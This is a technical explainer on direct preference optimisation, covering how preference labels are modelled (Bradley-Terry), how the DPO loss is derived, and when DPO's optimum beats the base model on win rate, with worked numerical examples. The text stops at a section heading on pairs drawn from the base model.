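# How preference labels are assumed to arise in direct preference optimisation, and what this means for win rates against the base model

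## Preference labels, the DPO loss and the win rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of texts. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and gives a probability to each possible continuation, called a response. Developers first train the model to imitate large amounts of writing, and usually then to imitate good answers. Later, they show a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, two responses to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. DPO uses these records to shift the model's probabilities towards the kind of response that judges prefer.

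*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, introduced DPO as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit one model to score responses, then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling at the time to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline, and that it took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings with which DPO worked.

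DPO starts from a base model, written π_ref. A common measure of success is the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers a response from the trained model to one from some opponent. When the opponent is the base model, a win rate above one half means that training helped by the judges' standard. Whether we should expect DPO to achieve this depends partly on how the preference labels were generated, and the derivation of the DPO loss makes a specific assumption about that.

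### What a preference dataset contains

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe a preference dataset by four ingredients: a distribution of prompts, p(x); two distributions of responses, one for each member of a pair, which may be the same; and a label process, the rule that determines which response is preferred. Whoever collects the data chooses the first three. The label process depends on the people or systems that give the labels, and the collector can influence it only indirectly, for instance by choosing whom to ask.

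To make one record, the collector draws a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and obtains a label. The record then holds the prompt, the winner y_w and the loser y_l. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats the label as the toss of a biased coin that picks y with probability p(y ≻ y' | x), the preference probability. The randomness comes from which person happens to answer, so a preference probability of 0.7 means that seven in ten people would pick y. The same number could also describe one person who picks y seven times in ten. With a single label per pair, the records look the same in both cases.

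The two response distributions together determine which pairs the labellers see, and how often. This is the comparison distribution. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define it over unordered pairs, so that it carries no information about who won. They then recover the preference probability from the records by Bayes' rule. If P(x, y, y') is the probability of a record in which y beats y', then

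p(y ≻ y' | x) = P(x, y, y') / (P(x, y, y') + P(x, y', y)).

The fraction is meaningful only for pairs that the comparison distribution can produce. In practice, almost every pair of long responses occurs at most once, so the preference probabilities have to be estimated with a model that generalises across pairs.

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, both responses come from the base model, but their own experiments depart from this. For summaries of forum posts, they used comparisons that earlier researchers had collected on samples from a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown language model, and they built a base model by training an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses. It is therefore safer to use two symbols, as Azar and colleagues do, with μ for the distribution that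 supplies the compared responses and π_ref for the base model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

DPO's derivation assumes that preference probabilities have the form that the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. Each response to a prompt has a hidden number r(x, y), its score (the literature on language models mostly says "reward"), and

p(y ≻ y' | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y'))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')),

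where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The relation is easier to handle in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a preference are simply the difference of the two scores. Only differences matter. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no preference probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

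The Bradley-Terry model places strong constraints on preference probabilities. Suppose that labellers prefer response A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. As Zhang and Ranganath point out, the model then fixes the probability that they prefer A to C, which must be about 0.778. The odds of A over B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the odds of B over C are 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so the odds of A over C are 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5. A measured value of 0.65 or 0.9 for A against C would contradict the model, although the order of the three responses would be the same. With ten responses there are 45 pairs, and the model has to reproduce all 45 preference probabilities from nine score differences.

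The formula assumes that a score exists and that the logistic function correctly turns a difference in scores into a probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats the training of language models as a voting problem, gives the general case as p(y ≻ y' | x) = F(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where the link function F is any increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). Different links correspond to different kinds of noise. If a labeller perceives each response's score with an independent error and picks the response whose score seems higher, errors with a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) produce the logistic link. Errors with a normal distribution produce another link, under which A would beat C in the example with probability 0.782. The difference from the logistic prediction is tiny here and widens when the preferences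 are more one-sided.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the score function r that makes the recorded labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. RLHF does this in its first stage.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the objective of RLHF's second stage. Given a score function r, find the policy π (a policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt) that maximises

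E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x comes from the prompt distribution and y from π. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], again with y drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant β > 0 sets its price: a small β lets the trained model move far from the base model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among responses on which the fitted scores are accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

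This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one expectation, divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β] = E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This looks like another Kullback-Leibler divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs that and leaves behind a term −log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

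π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that rises with the score, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. We can see the size of the effect in the earlier example by setting C's score to 0, which makes B's score 0.847 and A's 1.253, and assuming that the base model produces only these three responses.

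| Response | Score | Base model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.253 | 0.20 | 0.368 | 0.535 |
| B | 0.847 | 0.30 | 0.368 | 0.356 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.263 | 0.109 |

With β = 1 the best response gains a good deal and still only draws level with B, because the base model favoured B to begin with. Halving β puts A clearly ahead. (Notation varies between papers. Azar and colleagues write τ for this β, and Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse.)

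So far r is given and π_r follows from it. The step that makes DPO possible is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. On substitution it cancels:

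p(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π_r(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x))).

We can check this against the table. At β = 1, the probability of A grows by a factor of 1.84 and that of B by 1.23. The ratio of these factors is 1.5, which equals the odds of A over B.

What remains is ordinary curve fitting. Replace the unknown π_r by a trainable policy π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and choose θ so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. The DPO loss is

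L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))],

averaged over the dataset. Computing it for one record takes four numbers, namely the log-probabilities of winner and loser under the trained model and under the base model. Lambert writes it in four lines of code. At the start of training the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Each training step then raises the log-probability of the winner relative to that of the loser, with the largest weight on pairs that the current model orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can degenerate, and they print samples that repeat a single word.

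In principle, replacing the score function with a policy loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every response a positive probability, then for any score function there is a policy whose log-ratio to the base model, times β, equals that score up to a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. However, the proof allows the policy to be any distribution, and a neural network of fixed size cannot represent every distribution.

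Azar and colleagues also write the loss in its population form, which assumes unlimited data. Pairs come from μ, and each possible label counts in proportion to its preference probability. A policy that minimises this loss is the population optimum. When the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the population optimum is the π_r for the true score, so DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy.

### Win rate and Borda score

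The win rate of a policy π against a policy π' is

W(π, π') = E[p(y ≻ y' | x)], with x from the prompt distribution, y from π and y' from π'.

Ties are usually counted as half a win. This gives any policy a win rate of exactly 0.5 against itself, so a policy must score above 0.5 to beat the base model.

A closely related quantity describes a single response. Its Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda and his voting rule, is the chance that it beats a response drawn at random from a stated distribution μ:

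B_μ(y | x) = E[p(y ≻ y' | x)], with y' from μ.

If μ is the base model in the running example, A has a Borda score of 0.669, B of 0.580 and C of 0.384. The win rate against the base model is the average of these scores over the trained model's responses, which is 0.561 at β = 1 and 0.606 at β = 0.5. No policy can have a win rate above 0.669, the value for a model that always answers A. Borda scores depend on μ, so μ has to be stated with them. If the three responses were equally common under μ, A's score would be 0.626.

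Neither definition uses a hidden score, so both make sense for any set of preference probabilities, including sets that violate the Bradley-Terry model. They can therefore serve as a standard of comparison when that model fails. The Borda score is also linked to DPO's assumptions because, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes, following earlier work, fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

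A win rate can be interpreted only if the opponent and the judge are known. In the first DPO experiments with summaries, Rafailov and colleagues measured a win rate of about 61% for DPO against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. This is not the win rate against the base model.

### Why win rate is the yardstick

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation with a basis in the preference data alone. They consider any rule that takes a model, an opponent, a prompt distribution and the preference probabilities, and returns a number. Their first condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt x and each side has one fixed response, y from the model and y' from the opponent. The number must then be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that y is preferred. Their second condition, prevalence-consistency,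 applies to mixtures. If a model answers like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its evaluation must be the same 30:70 mixture of their two evaluations, and likewise for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Any distribution over a discrete set is a mixture of fixed choices, so applying the second condition to the prompts, the model and the opponent in turn breaks the evaluation into a weighted sum of cases with one prompt and two fixed responses. The first condition gives the value of each case, so the evaluation is E[h(p(y ≻ y' | x))], which is the win rate when h(p) = p. The share of recorded pairs that the trained model ranks correctly fails the second condition, because it gives weight to responses that the model may hardly ever produce.

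The proof is short and sound, but "only" covers a family of measures, one for each h, and these can rank models differently. Suppose one model beats the base model with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and another does so with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the rest. The first has the higher win rate, 0.60 against 0.57, but averaging log-odds instead of probabilities puts the second ahead, 1.43 against 0.41. The mixture condition is also a choice, and it rules out any measure that is based on a model's worst prompts or that rewards variety among its answers. The plain win rate, with h(p) = p, is the natural measure of whether judges would prefer the trained model's response to the base model's on a typical prompt.

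### Assumptions behind a win-rate claim

The DPO loss is neither a win rate nor any other member of that family. Zhang and Ranganath show that one policy can have a better DPO loss than another but a worse win rate. With enough assumptions, one can still prove that the trained model beats the base model. Such a proof may use any of the following assumptions.

1. A single score exists: each response to a prompt has one number, and the preference probability for any pair is an increasing function of the difference between the two numbers.
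2. The link is logistic: that increasing function is σ, so that log-odds equal score differences.
3. Labels are random and independent: each label is a fresh draw with the stated preference probability, and no label affects another.
4. All labellers share the score: labellers are interchangeable, and differences between their answers are noise around common numbers.
5. The comparison distribution covers what the model can say: every response that the base model or the trained model might produce also turns up in the compared pairs.
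6. The policy class can express the optimum: some setting of the network's parameters yields the policy π_r.
7. Data and optimisation suffice: there are enough records to pin down the preference probabilities, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

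## Labels drawn from one score with logistic noise

When all seven assumptions hold, DPO's population optimum is the policy π_r for the true score r. Judges then prefer this policy's response to the base model's at least half the time, for every prompt and every β.

### Why the win rate is at least one half

For a fixed prompt, we can omit x from the notation. The model π_r reweights each response y by the factor g(y) = exp(r(y)/β). For any threshold t, responses that score above t have factors larger than exp(t/β), and all other responses have factors of at most exp(t/β). The reweighting therefore cannot lower the total probability of the responses above t. Since this holds for every threshold, the trained model's scores are "stochastically higher" than the base model's.

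Now take any single opposing response y'. The chance of beating it, σ(r(y) − r(y')), increases with r(y). The average of an increasing function cannot fall when scores become stochastically higher, so the trained model beats y' at least as often as the base model does. If we average over responses y' from the base model, we get

W(π_r, π_ref) ≥ W(π_ref, π_ref) = 1/2.

Averaging over prompts preserves the inequality. Equality holds only if, on every prompt, all responses the base model can give have the same score.

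By the same argument, lowering β never reduces the win rate, because it multiplies the policy by another increasing function of the score. The argument also holds for each y' separately, so the trained model does at least as well against any third model as the base model does.

To find the size of the gain, write B(y) for the Borda score of y against the base model. Its average over the base model's own responses is 1/2, by symmetry. Taking all expectations over the base model,

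W(π_r, π_ref) = E[g(y)B(y)] / E[g(y)] = 1/2 + Cov(g(y), B(y)) / E[g(y)].

Both g and B increase with the score, so their covariance cannot be negative. The closest published result appears to be Zhang and Ranganath's formula for the win rate of the policy that RLHF and DPO both target. That formula is equivalent to the middle expression here, and the lower bound follows from it in one step.

### A worked example

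Suppose the base model has three possible responses to a prompt: poor, fair and good. Their base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. Judges then prefer good to fair, and fair to poor, with probability 0.731, and good to poor with probability 0.881. The Borda scores against the base model are 0.355 for poor, 0.569 for fair and 0.760 for good.

| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | KL divergence from base | Win rate against base |
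|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 50.0% |
| DPO, β = 4 | 0.412 | 0.317 | 0.271 | 0.02 | 53.3% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 0.08 | 56.7% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.32 | 63.2% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 0.92 | 71.4% |
| DPO, β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 76.0% |

The last row is the ceiling for any policy restricted to these responses. It is well short of 100% because the base model also gives the good response one time in five, which counts as a tie, and because judges sometimes pick the worse response. If judges never made that mistake, the ceiling would be 90%. A win rate of 63% can therefore reflect a larger change in the model than a reader might expect. Here, the good response has become more than twice as likely.

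### What the logistic form adds

The proof uses only the fact that the logistic function is increasing. DPO fits a logistic model even when the true link is some other increasing function F, and its population optimum then uses fitted scores r̂ in place of r. To extend the proof to such an F, we need to know that r̂ puts the responses in the right order.

They do, provided that both responses of each pair come independently from one distribution μ that covers all the responses, and that the policy can take any form. At the minimum of the population loss, its derivative with respect to each fitted score is zero, which means that

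B_μ(y) = E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y'))], with y' from μ.

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r̂(y) for every response, so the fitted scores have the same order as the Borda scores. When a true score and an increasing link lie behind the labels, the Borda scores in turn have the order of the true scores. So exp(r̂/β) is an increasing function of the true score, and the rest of the proof goes through. (Without a single true score, Borda scores under μ and under the base model can order the responses differently, and the guarantee can fail.)

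The form of the link affects the size of the gain, but in this example the amount of noise in the labels matters much more. Suppose the scores 0, 1 and 2 pass through a normal link, scaled so that a difference of 1 still gives a preference probability of 0.731. With pairs from the base model and β = 1, the win rate is 63.7%, compared with 63.2% for the logistic link. With the standard normal link, judges notice differences more reliably, and a difference of 1 gives 0.841. The win rate is then 76%, and the ceiling rises to 84%.

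### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses

A simpler method discards the losing responses and fine-tunes the base model on the winners. Suppose again that both responses of each pair come from the base model. A response y wins its comparison with probability B(y), and each comparison has one winner, so the distribution of winners is

π_win(y) = 2 π_ref(y) B(y).

The factor 2 makes the probabilities sum to one, because the average of B is 1/2. A model that learns this distribution perfectly has a win rate equal to the average of B over the winners:

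W(π_win, π_ref) = 2E[B(y)²] = 2(Var(B(y)) + 1/4) = 1/2 + 2 Var(B(y)).

With many prompts, the variance is the average of the variances for each prompt. Zhang and Ranganath proved this formula, which requires neither a score nor a link. If judges like all of the base model's responses to a prompt equally well, the variance is zero, and so is the improvement.

In the worked example the variance is 0.0255, so fine-tuning on winners gives a win rate of 55.1%. DPO matches this at a β of about 2.6 and exceeds it at lower β. Both methods multiply the base model's probabilities by an increasing function of the score. For fine-tuning on winners this function is B(y), which lies between 0 and 1 and has no parameter to adjust its strength. The good response is 2.1 times as likely to win as the poor one, so fine-tuning on winners raises its probability relative to the poor one by only that factor. DPO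 at β = 0.5 raises it by a factor of about 55.

Zhang and Ranganath show that this win rate stays below 1 if the base model has at least three possible responses. We can also prove that it never exceeds two thirds. To do so, we draw three responses from the base model and have judges label all three pairs independently. The winner of the first two represents the fine-tuned model's response, and the third represents the base model's. The fine-tuned model wins only when one of the first two responses beats both of the others. By symmetry, each of the three responses has the same chance of beating both others, and at most one can, so that chance is at most one third and the win rate is at most two thirds. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses a similar argument, with one extra draw, to bound the win rate of best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the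 base model and keeps the one with the highest score.

Stricter selection can raise the win rate further. Zhang and Ranganath extend their formula to any filter for choosing which responses to train on. The gain is the covariance between a response's chance of passing the filter and its Borda score, divided by the average chance of passing. This is the covariance formula above, with the filter in place of g. In the example, a filter that passed only good responses would reach the 76% ceiling but discard most of the data.

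### Expected score and win rate

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with the highest score has the best chance of being preferred to any other response, and so to any mixture of them. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that, without a KL penalty, a policy that puts all its probability on highest-scoring responses maximises the win rate against every opponent. The same policy is best if we replace the preference probability with any increasing function of it, such as the log-odds. DPO approaches this policy as β goes to 0, within the range of responses that the base model can give, but its loss is meaningful only for β above 0.

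With the penalty, the agreement ends. Among all policies with a given KL divergence from the base model, DPO's optimum has the highest expected score. Under the Bradley-Terry model this amounts to the highest average log-odds of beating the base model, which is a different quantity from the average probability of beating it. To maximise the win rate for a given divergence, we would replace the score by the Borda score:

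π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(c · B(y)),

where a larger c allows a larger divergence. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a policy of this form for a judge who always picks the higher score, and points out that it is only approximate when scores can tie. For the same kind of judge, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) calculates the best possible win rate at each divergence. If no two responses tie, the Borda scores of the base model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the trade-off is the same for every prompt. At c = 5, for example, the win rate is 81% and the divergence is 0.65.

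In the worked example, DPO loses almost nothing by maximising the wrong quantity. At the divergence that DPO reaches with β = 1, the best possible win rate is less than a hundredth of a percentage point higher than DPO's. The difference grows when a few responses have extreme scores. Suppose that the base model gives responses scoring 0, 3 and 10 with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. DPO with β = 2 raises the probability of the rare response to 0.39 and has a win rate of 78%. At the same divergence, a policy that gives the rare response a probability of only 0.26, and the middle one 0.73, has a win rate of 82%. DPO gives the step from 3 to 10 more than twice as much weight as the step from 0 to 3, although the Borda score rises by only 0.23 from 3 to 10, compared with 0.45 from 0 to 3.

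*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which the policy with the higher expected score has the lower win rate. Three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two responses in this proportion gives the highest expected score, 0.73. Always giving the third response has an expected score of 0.69, yet it beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. A KL penalty on its own cannot make DPO's optimum lose to the base model in this way, since the proof above covers every β.

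### The loss during training

The guarantee applies to the minimum of the loss, and real training may stop before it. At the very start of training, the loss and the win rate agree. Suppose that the pairs come from the base model, and consider a small change in the policy. At the starting point, the DPO loss weights each pair by the difference between the preference probability and one half. Averaging over the second response of the pair turns these differences into B(y) − 1/2, which is also what determines the change in the win rate. The calculation gives

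change in loss = −2β × change in win rate,

to first order. A sufficiently small step that lowers the loss at first order therefore raises the win rate, and this is true for any preference probabilities.

Later in training, a policy can have a lower DPO loss than another and also a lower win rate, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose base probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Judges prefer a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6. In each pair, one response comes from the model in training and the other from the base model. A policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.07 and 0.33 has a loss of about 0.59, and a policy with probabilities 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 has a loss of about 0.64. The first policy has the lower loss but wins less often, 69% of the time against about 70%, and is also slightly further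 from the base model. The differences are small, but because such reversals can happen, Zhang and Ranganath recommend measuring the win rate directly when choosing which saved version of a model to keep.

### Is the equivalence with RLHF conditional?

Everything so far relies on DPO and RLHF having the same optimum under the Bradley-Terry model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that this also requires RLHF's optimal policy to give the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the other.

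Their argument uses the quantity δ_π = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), which is positive when a policy makes the preferred response the more probable one. Write Δ for the score difference r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). The formula for the optimal policy gives

δ at RLHF's optimum = δ of the base model + Δ/β.

If the base model gives the worse response a much higher probability, the first term is very negative and the sum can remain negative. RLHF then leaves the worse response more probable, because raising the probability of the better one further would increase the divergence too much. But the DPO loss on a record always falls as δ_π rises. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO drives δ_π towards infinity in such cases, and that the two methods have different optima.

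Their proof takes a pair that violates the condition and shifts RLHF's optimal policy slightly towards y_w, so that δ_π rises by 2ε. The loss on this pair falls from −log σ(Δ) to −log σ(Δ + 2βε), so RLHF's optimum apparently does not minimise the DPO loss. But this calculation does not depend on the pair violating the condition. It would also work for a pair that satisfies the condition, which would contradict the other half of their theorem, that the optima agree when all pairs satisfy it.

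The missing ingredient is the records in which the other response won. With random Bradley-Terry labels, y_w wins with probability σ(Δ) and y_l wins with probability σ(−Δ). Let m = β(δ_π − δ_ref), where δ_ref is the base model's value. The expected loss on the pair is

ℓ(m) = −σ(Δ) log σ(m) − σ(−Δ) log σ(−m),

and its derivative is σ(m) − σ(Δ). This is zero only at m = Δ, where δ_π = δ_ref + Δ/β. That is RLHF's value, whether it is positive or negative.

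We can check this in the worked example at β = 4, where all three pairs violate the condition. Judges prefer the good response to the poor one 88% of the time, but the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of 0.271 and the poor one 0.412. For this pair, Δ = 2. Raising m from 2 to 3 lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.049 on records where the good response won, and raises it from 2.127 to 3.049 on records where the poor one won. The expected loss on the pair rises from 0.365 to 0.406. So the population optimum is still the same as RLHF's, with a win rate of 53% against the base model.

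Yang and colleagues themselves use δ_ref + Δ/β as DPO's optimum in a later proof, without conditions. The equivalence is therefore unconditional under the assumptions of this section. Their argument fits a different case, in which the same response in a pair always wins and the model can fit each pair separately. DPO then pushes δ_π upwards without limit for every such pair, including those on which the base model already favoured the winner.

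Even so, DPO raises the probability of better responses only relative to the base model, which need not make them more probable than worse ones. This matters when someone takes each model's single most probable response instead of sampling. In the example at β = 4, that response is the poor one both before and after training, so the win rate would be exactly 50%. It cannot fall below 50%, because a response can only replace the base model's most probable response if it has a higher score.

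Such cases seem to be common. Yang and colleagues measured their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated it. The average Δ/β was only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69. The probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of word probabilities, so differences in length or wording can make one response vastly more probable than another. The 45.5% figure may be inexact because the scores were probably not on the log-odds scale. If they were, an average Δ of 0.02 would mean, under the Bradley-Terry model, that the preferred response wins just 50.5% of the time. But even a Δ of 2 would add only 20 to δ_ref, less than half its standard deviation, so a better scale would probably still leave many violations.

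Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the base model worse. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. Between 53% and 60% of pairs then violated their condition. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, DPO had length-corrected win rates of 15% to 17%. Their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss to make preferred responses more probable outright, reached 24% to 28%. This is good evidence that a poor base model holds DPO back, as the KL penalty would lead us to expect. It does not show that DPO differs from RLHF, because the comparison included no RLHF model, and under the Bradley-Terry model RLHF with the same scores and β would aim at the same policy.

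## Labels that no single score can explain

The proof that DPO's optimum beats the base model assumed that the labels came from a hidden score. When no such score exists, the DPO loss still has a minimum, and we can still calculate the win rate there. That win rate depends on where the compared pairs came from.

### When preference probabilities fit a score

For a fixed prompt, let f(y, y') be the log-odds that judges prefer y to y'. Under the Bradley-Terry model, f(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'), so the scores cancel when we go around any triangle of responses:

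f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove the converse, that if the sum is zero for every triangle, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each response y can be given the score s(y) = f(y, y₀), where y₀ is any fixed response. The triangle of y, y' and y₀ then yields f(y, y') = s(y) − s(y'), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Only the triangles that contain y₀ need to be checked. With ten responses there are 36 of these, which is the difference between the 45 preference probabilities and the nine independent score differences available to match them.

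The clearest violation is a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. Every term in the sum is log 9, so the total is 6.59. No score can reproduce these preferences, because any score would rank A, B and C, and no ranking contains a cycle. Pooling people's answers can produce a cycle even when each person has a consistent ranking.

Preferences can also have a clear order and still not fit a single score. Take the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C, and let A beat C with probability 0.65 instead of the 0.778 that the Bradley-Terry model requires. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A then sum to 0.405 + 0.847 − 0.619 = 0.634, whereas the model requires zero. Some failures of this kind only mean that the link is not logistic, which the previous section showed does little harm. But no increasing link can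 fit these probabilities. Because A usually beats B, A would need the higher score, and would then beat C at least as often as B does. Yet A beats C with probability 0.65, and B beats C with probability 0.7.

### What the misfit costs

Wills and colleagues measure how far a set of preferences is from fitting a single score. They draw three responses independently from the distribution that supplies the pairs, square the sum around their triangle, and average over such draws. The result, called the triangle-curl, I, is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry score exists, ignoring pairs that never occur.

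They then use I to bound the excess loss. This is the DPO loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that can assign any probability to any pair. For the best possible score function,

(δ²/6) · I ≤ excess loss ≤ I/24.

Both bounds assume that no preference is certain. The lower bound also assumes that all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

Scoring each response by its average log-odds against a random opponent gives the score differences closest to the true log-odds in mean square. Wills and colleagues show that the remaining mean squared error is I/3. The second derivative of the logistic loss is never above 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds raises the loss by at most e²/8, and the average increase is at most I/24. The loss curves less where predictions are close to certain, which is why δ appears in the lower bound.

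We can compare the bounds with exact values for our two examples, assuming that the three responses are equally common in the pairs.

| Preferences | Sum around triangle | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Excess loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.089 | 0.0013 | 0.0034 | 0.0037 |
| Cycle of 0.9s | 6.59 | 9.66 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.402 |

In the first case, the fitted model predicts 0.552, 0.652 and 0.698. Each prediction is off by about 0.048, but the model ranks the responses correctly. In the cycle, the best fit gives every response the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. The loss for every comparison of different responses therefore stays at log 2, its value at the start of training.

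A larger network cannot remove this excess loss. For a standard type of neural network, Wills and colleagues split the upper bound into a part that shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper and wider, and a term, I/24, that does not change. A larger network can approximate any smooth score function more closely, but it still outputs one number per response, and the differences between these numbers always sum to zero around a triangle. More data reduces only a separate term for estimation error. The proof of the lower bound limits the size of the scores. This limit is unnecessary when there are finitely many responses, no preference is certain and every pair occurs. Any preferences that violate the triangle condition then leave a positive excess loss.

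To connect the loss to behaviour, Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy. This is how often the trained model, compared with the base model, has raised the probability of the response the judge prefers relative to the other response in the pair. They prove that it falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. (Within a restricted class of models the link is weaker: Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show that a loss close to the best the class can reach may go with a wrong ranking.)

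This accuracy is not a win rate, and Wills and colleagues do not present it as a full measure of response quality. A pair can count as correct even when both responses have become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability fell further. The accuracy also averages over the recorded pairs, which is the flaw noted earlier in measures of ranking accuracy.

### What the loss fits instead

Pukdee and colleagues describe what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong. Up to constants, the loss is

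E[KL(p ‖ p̂)],

where p is the true preference probability for a pair, p̂ is the fitted one, and the average is over the comparison distribution. Fitting therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often labellers saw it. If some Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, the weights do not matter, because the same model makes every term zero. Otherwise the fit sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs to gain accuracy on common ones.

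They also identify a way to collect data that guarantees a score. Suppose that the winner in each record comes from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. The odds of y over y' are then

p₊(y) p₋(y') / (p₊(y') p₋(y)),

so the score r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)) reproduces the preference probabilities exactly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When a score exists, some distribution of records with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but the actual records need not look like that.

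A developer can create such data by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. If the weak model is the base model, substituting the score into DPO's formula shows that the optimum at β = 1 is the strong model, so its win rate is that of the strong model against the base model. The data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but we can't infer from this whether judges prefer the strong model's responses, since no judge compared them.

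The first-order condition from the previous section still applies to data labelled by an actual judge when both responses in each pair come independently from μ. Its derivation does not assume a true score, so the fitted scores r̂ rank responses by their Borda score under μ even when the preferences contain cycles.

Several papers contain versions of this result. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves the first-order condition for a fitted Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states the ranking result for DPO, adapting earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) concludes from the same ranking that RLHF without a KL penalty always picks the response with the highest Borda score.

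### Pairs drawn from the base model

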